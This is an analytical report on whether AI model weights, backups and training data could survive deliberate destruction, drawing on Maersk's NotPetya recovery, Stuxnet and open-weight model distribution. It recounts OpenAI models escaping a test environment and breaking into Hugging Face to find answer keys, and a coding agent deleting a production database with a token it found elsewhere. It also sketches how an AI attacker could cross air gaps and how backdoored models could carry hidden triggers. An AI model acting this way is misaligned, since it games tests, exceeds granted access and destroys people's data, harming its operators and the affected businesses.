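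If any three of five shares can recover the key, a thief has to obtain three. An attacker who wants to destroy the key also has to eliminate three, since the remaining two cannot recover it. If either has a 10% chance of reaching any given holder, they succeed about 0.9% of the time, compared with 10% if one person holds the whole key. Splitting the key therefore reduces the risks of both theft and loss, but it fails against an attacker who can reach most of the holders. At a 90% chance per holder, the attacker destroys the key 99% of the time, which is worse than the 90% risk with a single holder.

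Splitting a key without spare shares makes loss more likely. Suppose two people hold one share each and both shares are needed to use the key. A thief with a 10% chance of getting each share obtains the key 1% of the time, but an attacker with the same chance of destroying each share succeeds 19% of the time, because losing either one is enough. Thiergart and colleagues suggest split knowledge as one way to ensure that two people approve any operation on the weights. That protects against a single dishonest employee, but it would protect against a strike only if spare shares were kept in other places, which a strict reading of RAND's key policy might forbid.

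### What is public about the companies' copies

The leading companies publish almost nothing about their backups. Mowshowitz had seen no promise like Anthropic's from any other developer. OpenAI evidently keeps at least some older models for a while. Häggström recalls that it withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then quickly brought GPT-4o back after a public outcry. RAND advises companies at SL4 and above to treat details of how they protect their weights as sensitive, so a careful company would not publicize its vaults. The lack of public information is therefore no evidence that vaults do not exist, and an attacker relying on public sources could not tell how many a company had, if any.

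A popular model has many live copies, because it runs in many data centres at once and every group of chips running it holds all the weights. At 25 chips per copy, 100,000 chips would hold about 4,000 copies of the trillion-parameter model. Servers usually load the weights into the chips' memory from disks in the same building, so each site keeps a copy even when the power fails. Like other replicas, these copies are more exposed to a malicious instruction than to bombs. A bombing campaign would also miss any copies outside the company's own data centres, such as those on isolated government networks or, for openly released weights, on the public's computers.

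An unreleased model needs far fewer copies, and an unfinished run may exist only in one cluster and its attached storage. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard chiefly for a developer close to fully automating AI research, whose best model would be worth more used internally than sold to customers. The developer would keep that model in one or a few enclaves, each in a single facility. A rival state would have more reason to destroy it than any of the company's other models. Unless the developer had sent an encrypted copy elsewhere and stored the key away from both the copy and the enclaves, a strike on those facilities could erase the model and leave the company with the older ones it was already selling.

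## Open-weight models and training data

When a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it gives up control over how many copies exist. In November 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its most capable model, on Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that the model ranked first among open-weight models and 13th among all models on Agent Arena, a leaderboard that scores models on real users' tasks.

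### Size and hardware

K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for the model, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. They would fill 5.6 TB at sixteen bits each, but the published version stores most of them in about four bits. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3, a July 2026 model that has the same number of parameters and takes up 1.56 TB (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). K3.1 Pro is probably about the same size, so a single 40 TB tape could hold 25 copies.

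That is too large for a home computer but not for a single server. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page on a model hub for Dell's customers lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as suitable. The server has eight of these chips, each with 288 GB of memory, and six are enough to hold the files. Four are not, so under Yudkowsky's limit of four GPUs the owner would have to compress the model further. The model also doesn't depend on American chips. Moore Threads, a Chinese chip company, had it running on its own cards within two days of the release, according to IT之家's *Day-0 支持*.

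On a server without GPUs, K3.1 Pro would run faster than the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, because it uses only about 104 billion parameters for each token, or roughly 52 GB at four bits. A server processor that reads 500 GB a second could produce at most nine or ten tokens a second, provided the server had enough ordinary memory for the whole model. That is faster than most people read, but the model reasons at length before it answers, and 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than half an hour.

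### Copies that nobody can list

Hugging Face is only one of the places that hold Kimi models. NVIDIA's *Moonshotai* page also offers K3.1 Pro for download. Moonshot AI's page for K3 links to ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models. An older model, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, is on another Chinese site, GitCode. Alibaba Cloud, Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks, which rent out computing power, had prepared their systems for K3 by its release day, according to *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区，登顶“抱抱脸”平台趋势榜榜首* (李, 2026). Each needs its own copy to serve the model to customers. A private Hugging Face user has also posted an apparently complete copy of K3.

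Download counts give only a rough idea of how far a model has spread. Hugging Face shows the figure 5.35 million beside Moonshot AI's older model, *Kimi K2.5*, apparently its number of downloads. But AI World points out that one user may download a model many times, either to use it again or to make it look popular. The count also misses copies made from an earlier download. Many people use a model without downloading it. Users sent 17 million requests to K3.1 Pro on Nvidia's servers in 30 days.

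Nobody has to report making a copy. K3.1 Pro's licence allows people to use, modify and redistribute it, with conditions only for large businesses, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Modified versions make it harder to find every copy. A program can recognize an exact copy of a file by its fingerprint, a short number computed from the contents, but further training or compression changes the fingerprint. An open letter led by Nvidia in July 2026 argued for open models but acknowledged, "Once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes this as a weakness in Nvidia's case, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is released.

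Some people download models so that nobody can take them away. 华尔街见闻's *刚刚Kimi K3开源！2.8万亿参数全面开放，海外开发者称其为“本地版Fable 5* reports that the head of a small American AI company urged everyone to download K3 for this reason and compared it to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Half an hour before the release, nearly 3,700 developers were waiting to download it. Suppose that only one in ten of them kept a full copy, and that an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one. The attacker would have about a 2% chance of destroying all 370, and would need a 99.8% chance against each copy to have an even chance.

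Those figures favor the attacker because they are based on the assumption that it can find the copies. A network search would miss any disk that was unplugged at the time, so the attacker could never confirm that it had erased the last copy.

A large open model that few people wanted might survive in only a handful of places. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open models, found that adoption varies enormously even among models of similar size. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had 17 to 20 times the study's adoption target for its size, while the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short of its target.

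### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, and they escaped the test environment to look for the test's answers on Hugging Face's servers. They got in on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out two days later, according to The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* stresses that OpenAI did not intend the escape or the break-in.

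Hugging Face found no sign that the intruders had altered public models or datasets, and there are no reports of lost models. But the intruders wanted an answer key and had no reason to delete anything, so the incident is weak evidence of how well the site would survive an attempt to erase it. They gained administrator control over parts of its internal systems. If an attacker had used such control to wipe the site, users could have re-uploaded the popular models from their own disks. A model that nobody else had downloaded could have been restored only from Hugging Face's backups or its developer's own copy.

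During the investigation, Hugging Face's staff first tried Anthropic's closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked them from analysing the attack. They switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own hardware. A developer recovering from a strike could also run an open model, even if every company that sells access to closed models was offline.

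### How far back a strike could push the world

If a strike destroyed every closed model, the best open model would become the best in the world. The loss of capability would therefore be no greater than the gap between the best closed and best open models. Researchers usually express this gap in months, by finding how long ago a closed model first reached the best open model's score on a set of tests.

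Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that the best open models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. The difference in score was about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the average lag was about three months in October 2025, and the lag in hacking and other cyber skills was six to seven months in October 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months.

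*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on public tests, but by eight to ten months on private tests, which developers cannot see in advance. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. Moonshot's own results for K3.1 Pro are also uneven. The model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, almost level with the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On a scientific version of the test, it scored 38.1%, against 68.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

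Four to ten months is a reasonable range for the gap between open-weight models and the closed models on public sale, but closed developers also have unreleased models. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was more capable than anything OpenAI was then selling. A strike that erased such models would eliminate a lead larger than the published gap. Moonshot also left cybersecurity data out of K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. The released model solves 81% of the problems on one of Moonshot's internal security tests, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions.

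The gap between the leader and the best open model limits what an attacker can gain by hunting down a rival's backups. If the best open model is four months behind the leader and a rival is six months behind, that rival could lose every copy of its weights and download a better model than the one it lost. Erasing weights sets back only rivals that are ahead of the best open model, and by no more than their lead over it.

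Open models would also limit an attacker who wanted to remove a dangerous ability from the world. Destroying every copy of the closed models might remove an ability they gained two months ago, since open models probably lack it, but only until someone trained another model with that ability. If closed models gained it a year ago, some open model probably has it by now.

### Which training data could a developer collect again?

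A surviving copy of a model does not include the data for training a successor. Moonshot released K3 with a technical report and three pieces of software used in training, but not the training data. The estimates below are rough and assume that a developer has lost its own copy but still has money, staff and ordinary servers.

| Kind of data | Other holders | Can the developer collect it again? | Rough time |
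|---|---|---|---|
| Released text corpora | Many | Yes, by downloading them | Hours to days |
| A fresh crawl of the web | None needed | Yes, but only today's web | Weeks |
| Licensed or privately scraped collections | Often the original owners | Mostly | Weeks to a year |
| Human feedback | Perhaps none | Only by paying for a new set | Months |
| Users' conversations | Perhaps none | No, only new ones | As long as the first time |
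| Training environments | Perhaps none | Yes, by rebuilding them | Months |

Public text is the easiest training data to replace. A developer could download the 44 TB of FineWeb in under ten hours over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If every copy of such a corpus were lost, the developer could crawl the web again, which typically takes Common Crawl about two weeks per snapshot. But a new crawl cannot recover pages that have disappeared. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. Many sites also now refuse AI companies' crawlers, and more of the text on the web is AI-generated than before.

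If a developer loses licensed material, the publisher normally still has the original and can send it again. Private collections that the developer made itself take longer to replace. According to a US court ruling of June 2025, Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Other copies of most of those books exist, but a developer that lost the scans would have to buy and scan the books again.

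Human feedback consists largely of people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Meta collected more than a million such comparisons for its Llama 2 model, in weekly batches, so a developer that lost its data would probably need months to replace it. It could save time by having a surviving model do some of the judging. The data would be easy to back up, because a million comparisons at ten kilobytes each take up 10 GB, which fits on a thumb drive.

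Training environments are practice tasks with automatic checks, in which a model learns by trial and error. The test that OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on in July had 898 problems built from real software flaws. If an engineer needed a day to rebuild each problem, ten engineers would need about four months. A leading developer has far more tasks than that, since Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro in hundreds of subject areas. However, AI can now write much of the code, and Moonshot released a program with K3 that runs such environments, so a developer would not have to write that part from scratch.

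Users' conversations are different because nobody can recreate them. A developer could collect new ones only after its service was running again and users had returned.

The developer could replace the data while rebuilding the clusters, so these delays could overlap with the rebuilding time. Crawling the web takes ordinary servers, and collecting feedback takes only enough chips to run a model. If new clusters took 18 months and the data took 12, destroying the data would not delay the developer any further. Destroying the data would matter more if the developer could rent other clusters within weeks, or if the data was impossible to replace.

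### A large store with no second copy

Even a wealthy organization can leave a large store of data without a backup. On 26 September 2025, a fire that started in lithium-ion batteries at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon destroyed G-Drive, an online drive where officials kept about 858 TB of working files. The Ministry of Personnel Management was among the worst affected because it had required its staff to keep all their work there. Other systems at the centre had backups, but G-Drive had none outside the building.

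The interior ministry said an outside backup of G-Drive was impossible because the system used large-capacity, low-performance storage. The amount of data alone cannot have prevented a backup. The 858 TB would have fitted on 48 of the 18 TB tapes common at the time, and one drive writing 400 megabytes a second could have filled them in 25 days. Google had restored nearly twice as much from tape in 2012. The storage may well have been too slow to copy while officials were using it, but that was because of how the government had built the system.

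An AI developer could make the same choice for its largest and least-used data, and outsiders would probably not know. Users' conversations are especially at risk of permanent loss. A company that promises to delete them on request has a reason not to back them up on tapes it cannot easily edit, and it could not collect them again after a fire or a strike.

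## Backups on the same network: Maersk in 2017 and PocketOS in 2026

The South Korean government lost G-Drive because it kept everything in one building. The Danish shipping company Maersk, by contrast, kept live copies of its user directory (the database that records who may log in to which computers) on about 150 servers around the world. In June 2017, malware destroyed nearly all of those copies within about an hour.

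### How Maersk lost its directory

The malware, NotPetya, arrived in an update to M.E.Doc, a program companies use to file taxes in Ukraine. It displayed a ransom note, but its purpose was to destroy data. The United States and Britain later blamed Russia's armed forces. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a server in Maersk's Ukrainian office downloaded the update on 22 June, and the malware lay dormant for five days before spreading through the company's network in seven minutes. Within about an hour, it had encrypted the machines it reached.

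Maersk lost 49,000 laptops, about 3,500 of its 6,200 servers and about 1,000 of its 1,200 applications, according to Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* (2019). Only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked. Adam Banks, the technology chief, decided to shut down the whole network. That took six to eight hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), more than fifty times as long as the malware had taken to spread.

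The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the Most Devastating Cyber Attack in History* gives the figure of 150 directory servers. Directory servers copy every change to one another so that staff can still log in if one server or office fails. But all of Maersk's ran Windows, shared a network and accepted commands from the same administrators. One of those administrators had logged on to the Ukrainian server the day before the attack, and NotPetya stole the credentials, which worked across the entire network.

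NotPetya attacked each server directly, whereas the Gmail bug relied on the storage software to repeat a deletion. If 149 servers had each faced an independent 90% chance of destruction, Maersk would have lost them all in about one in 6.6 million such attacks. But the stolen account exposed all the servers to the same failure, so the number of replicas hardly mattered.

### The copy that survived

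One directory server was off at the time because of a 48-hour power cut. Banks says it was in Lagos, Nigeria, as does Andy Powell, who later ran Maersk's security. The Cipher Brief says it was in Ghana, but the two executives are more likely to be right. A local administrator removed the server's hard drive, and Maersk flew the drive out and used it to rebuild the directory.

Maersk's executives call this luck, though it was less unlikely than it sounds. If each of 150 servers is off for 1% of the time, or under four days a year, there is a 78% chance that at least one is off at any moment. Still, nobody had planned it, and the server would probably not have survived if the power had come back while the malware was spreading.

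Accounts differ on how much that drive helped Maersk recover. Powell said it was the only reason the company could recover, according to Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*. Banks said it saved up to four weeks. Banks's estimate is more plausible, because NotPetya had not infected the Linux machines, the mainframes or the central storage network, and Maersk could still restore its ordinary data from backups. The Cipher Brief's claim that Maersk had no backups is therefore too strong. The company lacked the directory and the backup index, which was on an infected server.

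An AI developer could have the same problem if losing its clusters also meant losing the list of what is on its tapes and the accounts needed to open them. Like the decryption keys, these take up very little space, so the developer could easily keep offline copies of them too.

### What the recovery took

How long Maersk took to recover depends on what counts as recovery. Powell said restoring the directory took nine days and the target should be 24 hours, according to The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. Maersk's chairman told the World Economic Forum that staff had reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days, SecurityWeek reports. Idaho National Laboratory says the global applications were running after 13 days and everything was running after several weeks. Deloitte, one of the contractors, says in *Delivering sustainable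 transformation* that rebuilding all of Maersk's technology took five weeks. Banks said in 2025 that the business was not fully back online for three months.

Estimates of the cost have grown. Maersk's *2017 Annual Report* put the effect on profit at $250–300 million, about 1% of that year's revenue. Banks put the cost at $350 million in 2019, and in 2025 he put it at $700 million, excluding lost revenue. The annual report is the best guide to the damage in 2017, while the $700 million figure may include spending that the company would not have counted at the time.

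Microsoft broke the malware's encryption, but only one machine at a time, so Banks chose to rebuild everything from a clean installation. Maersk also bought laptops from ordinary shops. An AI developer could not replace its clusters that way, but it might not have to after an attack like this, because erasing a disk does not damage the chips.

Banks and Powell both concluded that a backup connected to the network is no longer safe. Banks also regretted that Maersk had let administrators keep their privileges permanently. He guessed that if they had needed permission each time they used those privileges, the malware would have hit 400 to 500 machines instead of 55,000. Maersk would then have kept most of its directory servers, even without a tape or a power cut.

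### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicle records. It kept the live database its customers relied on with a hosting company called Railway. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted that database along with its regular backups.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a separate test environment, it ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. It used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file. The volume turned out to hold the production database. Railway stored the backups in the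 same volume, so a single command deleted both in about nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. Crane complained that every Railway token could do this, which Railway disputes. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, giving the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that narrower tokens existed but that the choice was not obvious when creating one. Deletions made through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, but the agent used an older route that deleted data immediately.

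When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Models' accounts of their own reasons are unreliable, but nothing suggests that the agent was trying to destroy the backups. It didn't need to look for them, because they were stored in the volume it was deleting.

At first, the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On the Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

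On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all of it back. Railway keeps "disaster backups" for every customer at another site, whether or not the customer asks for them, but Abdelwahab did not say whether the recovered data came from these. The deletion had made the customer's own backups "look unavailable" on the website, which suggests that at least some of the files still existed. Crane's claim that the backups were gone was reasonable at the time but probably wrong.

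For more than a day, neither the data's owner nor the company storing it knew whether a copy had survived, and an outside attacker would have known even less. A developer recovering from a strike could also lose days finding out whether it still had a copy, unless it had tested its archives beforehand.

The three-month-old copy was a poor substitute for the lost data, because a rental firm needs to know which customers are coming that day. Old model weights keep their value better. The best open-weight models trail the closed models on sale by four to ten months, so a leading developer that restored three-month-old weights would still be one to seven months ahead of anything it could download.

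Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by every route, and to the backups as well. With that delay, Crane could have reversed the deletion. It would not have helped Google in 2012, when more than a month passed before anyone noticed that a program was erasing the wrong music. Nor would it stop an intruder who had taken over Railway's systems and could switch the delay off. The offsite backups gave better protection because a customer's token could not delete them, though someone with control of Railway might be able to.

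### How often ransomware gangs reach the backups

PocketOS lost its backups by accident, but ransomware attackers target backups because a victim who can restore its data has less reason to pay. In 2024 Sophos, which sells security software, surveyed nearly 3,000 organizations that ransomware had hit in the previous year. Attackers had tried to compromise the backups in 94% of cases, and 57% of those attempts succeeded, so slightly more than half of the victims had their backups compromised.

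The success rate varied by industry, from 30% in technology and telecoms to 79% in energy and utilities. That gap suggests that competent defence makes a large difference. This is encouraging for AI developers, though they would face attackers more capable than a typical gang. Veeam, a backup company, reported higher figures in the same year. Attackers went after backups in 96% of cases and affected at least some of them in 76%.

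Both companies profit when customers worry about their backups, and both relied on victims' own reports. They also counted only organizations that had suffered an attack, which leaves out firms that kept intruders out. The figures are good evidence that attackers routinely look for backups, but weaker evidence of how often victims lose every copy, because a victim may count its backups as compromised when the attackers reached only some of them.

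A criminal gang can also stop once the victim has lost enough data to pay a ransom, so it has no reason to hunt for a forgotten disk in another office. A state that wanted to erase a rival's model would have to find and destroy every copy.

### What an AI attacker changes

NotPetya spread faster than Maersk's staff could respond, even without AI, so greater speed alone would have added little. But it could not adapt. It was written for Windows and did not affect Maersk's Linux machines and mainframes. An AI agent can read what it finds and try something else, as Cursor did when it came across the token. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face gained administrator control over parts of its systems within two days.

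Keeping copies on different kinds of software gives less protection against an AI agent than it gave Maersk against NotPetya. NotPetya's creators would have had to prepare a separate attack for each kind of software, while an AI agent might devise one once inside the network. The agent could also find more of the copies, because backup schedules, storage bills and staff messages about where things are kept are usually on the same network as the data, and it could read all of them in an afternoon.

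Scale would matter most to an attacker with several targets. If a human team had only enough experts to attack one rival at a time, its first strike would warn the others. If it struck five rivals a day apart, the last would have four days to unplug its backups. Thousands of copies of a capable model could work on all five at once and strike in the same minute. Maersk needed hours to shut down its network, which suggests that none of the five would have time to disconnect anything.

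Defenders will have AI as well. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours the attacker and nine that it favours the defender, and found no single answer to which side AI will help. One argument for the attacker's advantage is that an attacker needs to succeed only once. That is true of stealing model weights, but an attacker who wants to erase them has to destroy every copy.

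If one of those copies is a tape on a shelf, the attacker's speed and numbers don't help destroy it. In the earlier example of nine replicas and one tape, suppose the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each replica and an even chance of destroying the tape, perhaps by raiding the vault. The attacker then destroys everything 19% of the time. If a much better AI raises the chance against each replica to 99.9%, the attacker destroys everything just under 50% of the time, and no further improvement in hacking can raise that above 50%. An attacker who can work only through the network can't reach the tape, so the chance of destroying everything is zero in both cases.

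An attacker trying to destroy offline copies gains more from waiting than from acting quickly, because someone has to connect each copy to write to it. Idaho National Laboratory notes that backups made after malware has altered a system are less useful for recovering it. Banks described a common precaution of unplugging backup disks in weekly rotation. With four disks, an intruder who stayed hidden for four weeks would be able to reach all of them. Maersk's server in Lagos would have been just as vulnerable if NotPetya had still been running when the power returned.

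A developer can avoid this by never reusing its tapes. If it writes a new tape each month and stores it permanently, an intruder who hid for six months could spoil only the latest six, and the developer would lose about six months of progress. Tape is cheap, so this precaution costs almost nothing. The developer could also catch the intruder sooner by reading each new tape on a machine that is never connected to the network and checking that the model still runs.

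Restoring a tape is also risky, because if the developer loads its only good copy into a cluster that the intruder still controls, the intruder can reach it. The developer should keep a second, identical tape offline and, as Maersk did, start from clean machines. The intruder might also try to trick or bribe an employee into fetching the tape, and people have carried malware into isolated systems before.

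Wiping a developer's clusters would therefore gain an attacker much more if no such tape existed. The developer might then have to train its best model again, which could take months even with all its chips intact. If it had a tape, it would have to reinstall its software and load the weights. Maersk, which had no plan for losing everything at once, reinstalled some 49,000 machines in ten days and took five weeks to rebuild the rest. A prepared developer could probably do better, so a purely digital strike that missed the tape might gain the attacker only a few weeks.

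## Isolated networks: Stuxnet and AI models behind air gaps

Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz had no connection to the internet, but the malware now known as Stuxnet got into its control systems in 2007, and a later version was still running there in 2010. Most accounts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. A developer that keeps its model weights behind an air gap relies on the same kind of barrier as Natanz did.

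### How Stuxnet got in

Natanz enriches uranium in fast-spinning centrifuges controlled by small industrial computers. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) reasoned that Stuxnet must have reached those computers on a removable drive, perhaps carried by staff who did not know it was infected.

Later reports agree that someone with permission to be in the plant carried the malware in, but they disagree about who it was. According to Zetter and Modderkolk's *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (2019), the CIA and Mossad asked Dutch intelligence for help in 2004, and an Iranian engineer recruited by the Dutch got into the plant by posing as a mechanic. NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019) adds that the engineer visited several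 times, collected details of the computers and brought the malware in on a USB stick around September 2007. The newspaper de Volkskrant later named a Dutchman, Erik van Sabben, instead. According to SecurityWeek, one of the newspaper's sources said the malware was in a water pump he installed.

The attackers seem to have lost that direct route by 2009. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, infers this in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) by comparing the two versions. Someone had to bring the early version to the right machine, while the later one could copy itself across a local network and onto USB sticks. The attackers released the later version at five Iranian companies that supplied the nuclear industry, and contractors unknowingly carried it on their laptops and drives to the site and to their other clients. It eventually reached about 100,000 computers worldwide,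 and a Belarusian antivirus company came across it in 2010, nearly three years after the first version had entered the plant.

### How much damage it did

Iran has never published its losses, so outsiders have had to rely on reports by UN nuclear inspectors. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, or 11.5% of the 8,692 it had installed at the peak. *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program*, by Bob in the Jerusalem Post, gives a higher figure of around 2,000, or 23%.

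The problems were concentrated in one module of 2,952 centrifuges. If all 1,000 lost centrifuges were in that module, Stuxnet destroyed a third of it. But officials close to the inspectors said that up to 10% of the plant's centrifuges could fail in a normal year, so the attack may have done little more damage than an extra year of ordinary breakage.

Stuxnet may not have caused all of the failures. A badly made batch of centrifuges could have broken down on its own, though Albright and colleagues pointed out that this would not explain why the machines took so long to fail. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of Stuxnet's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive".

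MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay on threats to sabotage AI projects, cites the 11% figure as a reason to doubt that malware could destroy most of a rival's AI chips. But the attackers may have held back. Langner argues that they could have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once through each infected controller, but chose to wear the machines out slowly so that Iranian engineers would blame themselves. The early version of Stuxnet attacked only six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in a module. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), this could have damaged many machines without making the operator suspicious.

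The 11% figure is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could do if it didn't mind being discovered. MIRI's argument about the variety of AI hardware is better. Rivals' chips differ in make, location and owner, so some owners could switch off the power before an attack reached them, though they would have to act faster than Maersk, which took hours.

### The delay, and the centrifuges in the storeroom

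Estimates of the delay to Iran's programme range from nothing to about two years. *Stuxnet*, an article in a student journal, reports that American officials put it at 18 months to two years. Langner also estimated two years. Barzashka thought the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed, and that it may have benefited Iran overall.

Iran's production of enriched uranium rose while the centrifuges were failing. The Cato Institute notes that Iran's stock grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. That growth rules out a crippling blow but not a delay, since the stock might have grown faster without the attack. Albright and colleagues noted that output was far below the centrifuges' design capacity, but Iran's centrifuges had never worked well. The evidence best fits a temporary slowdown, probably of less than two years.

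The effect was modest partly because Iran had plenty of spares. In the summer of 2010 it was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. Langner thought that destroying every running machine at once would have delayed Iran by no more than the same two years. He compared this with a 1981 earthquake that destroyed 4,000 centrifuges in Pakistan, which still went on to build a bomb.

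Stuxnet could not have damaged an unplugged centrifuge or erased a tape on a shelf. An AI developer can afford to store a spare copy of its weights, which costs a few hundred dollars, but chips are expensive enough that few developers would keep more of them in storage than in use.

### What the attackers needed, and what an AI could supply

Three years passed between the request to the Dutch and the USB stick. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) describes years of planning and simulation on the American side. Langner concluded that the attackers must have tested the malware on a working group of centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, because empty ones would have behaved differently. The attackers also seem to have known which devices controlled the motors, information Iran had not given the inspectors. Some of this knowledge soon went out of date. Iran later changed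 the number of centrifuges in each group, which would have made the early version of the malware useless.

Erasing files takes much less preparation than breaking centrifuges, because the attacker doesn't have to understand a physical process. Developers buy much of their storage equipment from ordinary suppliers, so an attacker could buy the same equipment and practise on it. An advanced AI could write and test the software and work out a site's layout from stolen documents. Preparation might then take weeks, rather than the years it took for Stuxnet.

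The air gap would still limit what the AI could do after getting in. In August 2010 Iran's telecoms provider blocked the servers the attackers had been using to monitor and adjust Stuxnet. After that they could no longer do either, and they had never had a way to switch it off on an infected controller. An AI attacker outside the gap would have the same problem. To make decisions inside, it would need a model there and chips to run it. Stuxnet was about half a megabyte, while a large open-weight model takes up more than a terabyte. A small model would fit on a USB stick but would be less capable. A centrifuge plant has no chips suitable for running a large model, but an AI developer's enclave has many.

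The AI would still need a person or a piece of equipment to cross the gap. It could remotely find the site's contractors and break into their computers, or persuade an employee to help. Langner considers contractors the best way into a well-defended site because their own security is usually much worse, but an attacker who uses them has to wait until one visits.

This waiting makes it harder to strike several rivals at once. Suppose five rivals each have an isolated site, and the attacker has an 80% chance of getting into any one of them in a given month. The chance of getting into all five that month is only 33%. The attacker could instead enter each site when possible and leave the malware dormant until a set date. But if each site has a 5% chance of discovering the malware each month, the chance that at least one of the five finds it within six months is 79%, and a single discovery could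 warn the others.

### Other malware built for isolated networks

In *Jumping the Air Gap* (2021), the security company ESET counted 17 families of malware built to attack isolated networks over 15 years. All of them used USB drives to cross the gap. ESET found no attacks that used other methods academics have demonstrated, such as sound or radio signals from a computer's parts. The malware was mainly for spying, so the survey is better evidence that states can get into isolated networks than that they can destroy what is there.

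The survey could include only malware that somebody had found. Parts of a sabotage program called fast16 date from 2005, but researchers did not describe it publicly until 2026. Other programs may still be undiscovered, and failed attempts are even less likely to become public.

An air gap with a narrow outgoing link protects model weights much better against theft than against destruction. A thief has to get the weights out, and under RAND's strictest limit on outgoing data, transferring 2 TB would take 40 months. An attacker who wants to erase the weights only has to get a small program in.

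### A running network and a tape on a shelf

An isolated network in daily use needs software updates, replacement parts, new data and visits from engineers. Suppose 20 drives or laptops cross the gap each week, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing in undetected malware. The chance that at least one brings it in over a year is 65%.

A tape on a shelf has no such traffic. The developer connects it once to write it and perhaps once more to read it, and at the same odds the combined risk is 0.2%. Apart from attacking the vault itself, an attacker can only corrupt the data before the developer writes it to the tape, or wait until the developer loads the tape into an infected machine. Starting from clean machines, as Maersk did, deals with the second threat. Corruption before storage is harder to rule out because the tape would still read without errors.

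### Corrupting the copy before it is stored

fast16 was designed to make scientific calculations come out slightly wrong. It altered high-precision calculation software while it was running and spread from machine to machine, so that computers across a whole facility would give the same wrong answer, according to SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026). Checking one computer against another would then have revealed nothing. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) considers it almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and says that someone used it against Iran years before Stuxnet.

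A similar attack on an AI developer could corrupt a training run for months while the backup system saved the corrupted results. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which gives it hidden behaviour that serves the attacker. They expect developers to detect sabotage fairly easily, because a damaged model does worse on tests. Subversion is harder to find, because the model can behave normally until a particular phrase or situation triggers the hidden behaviour.

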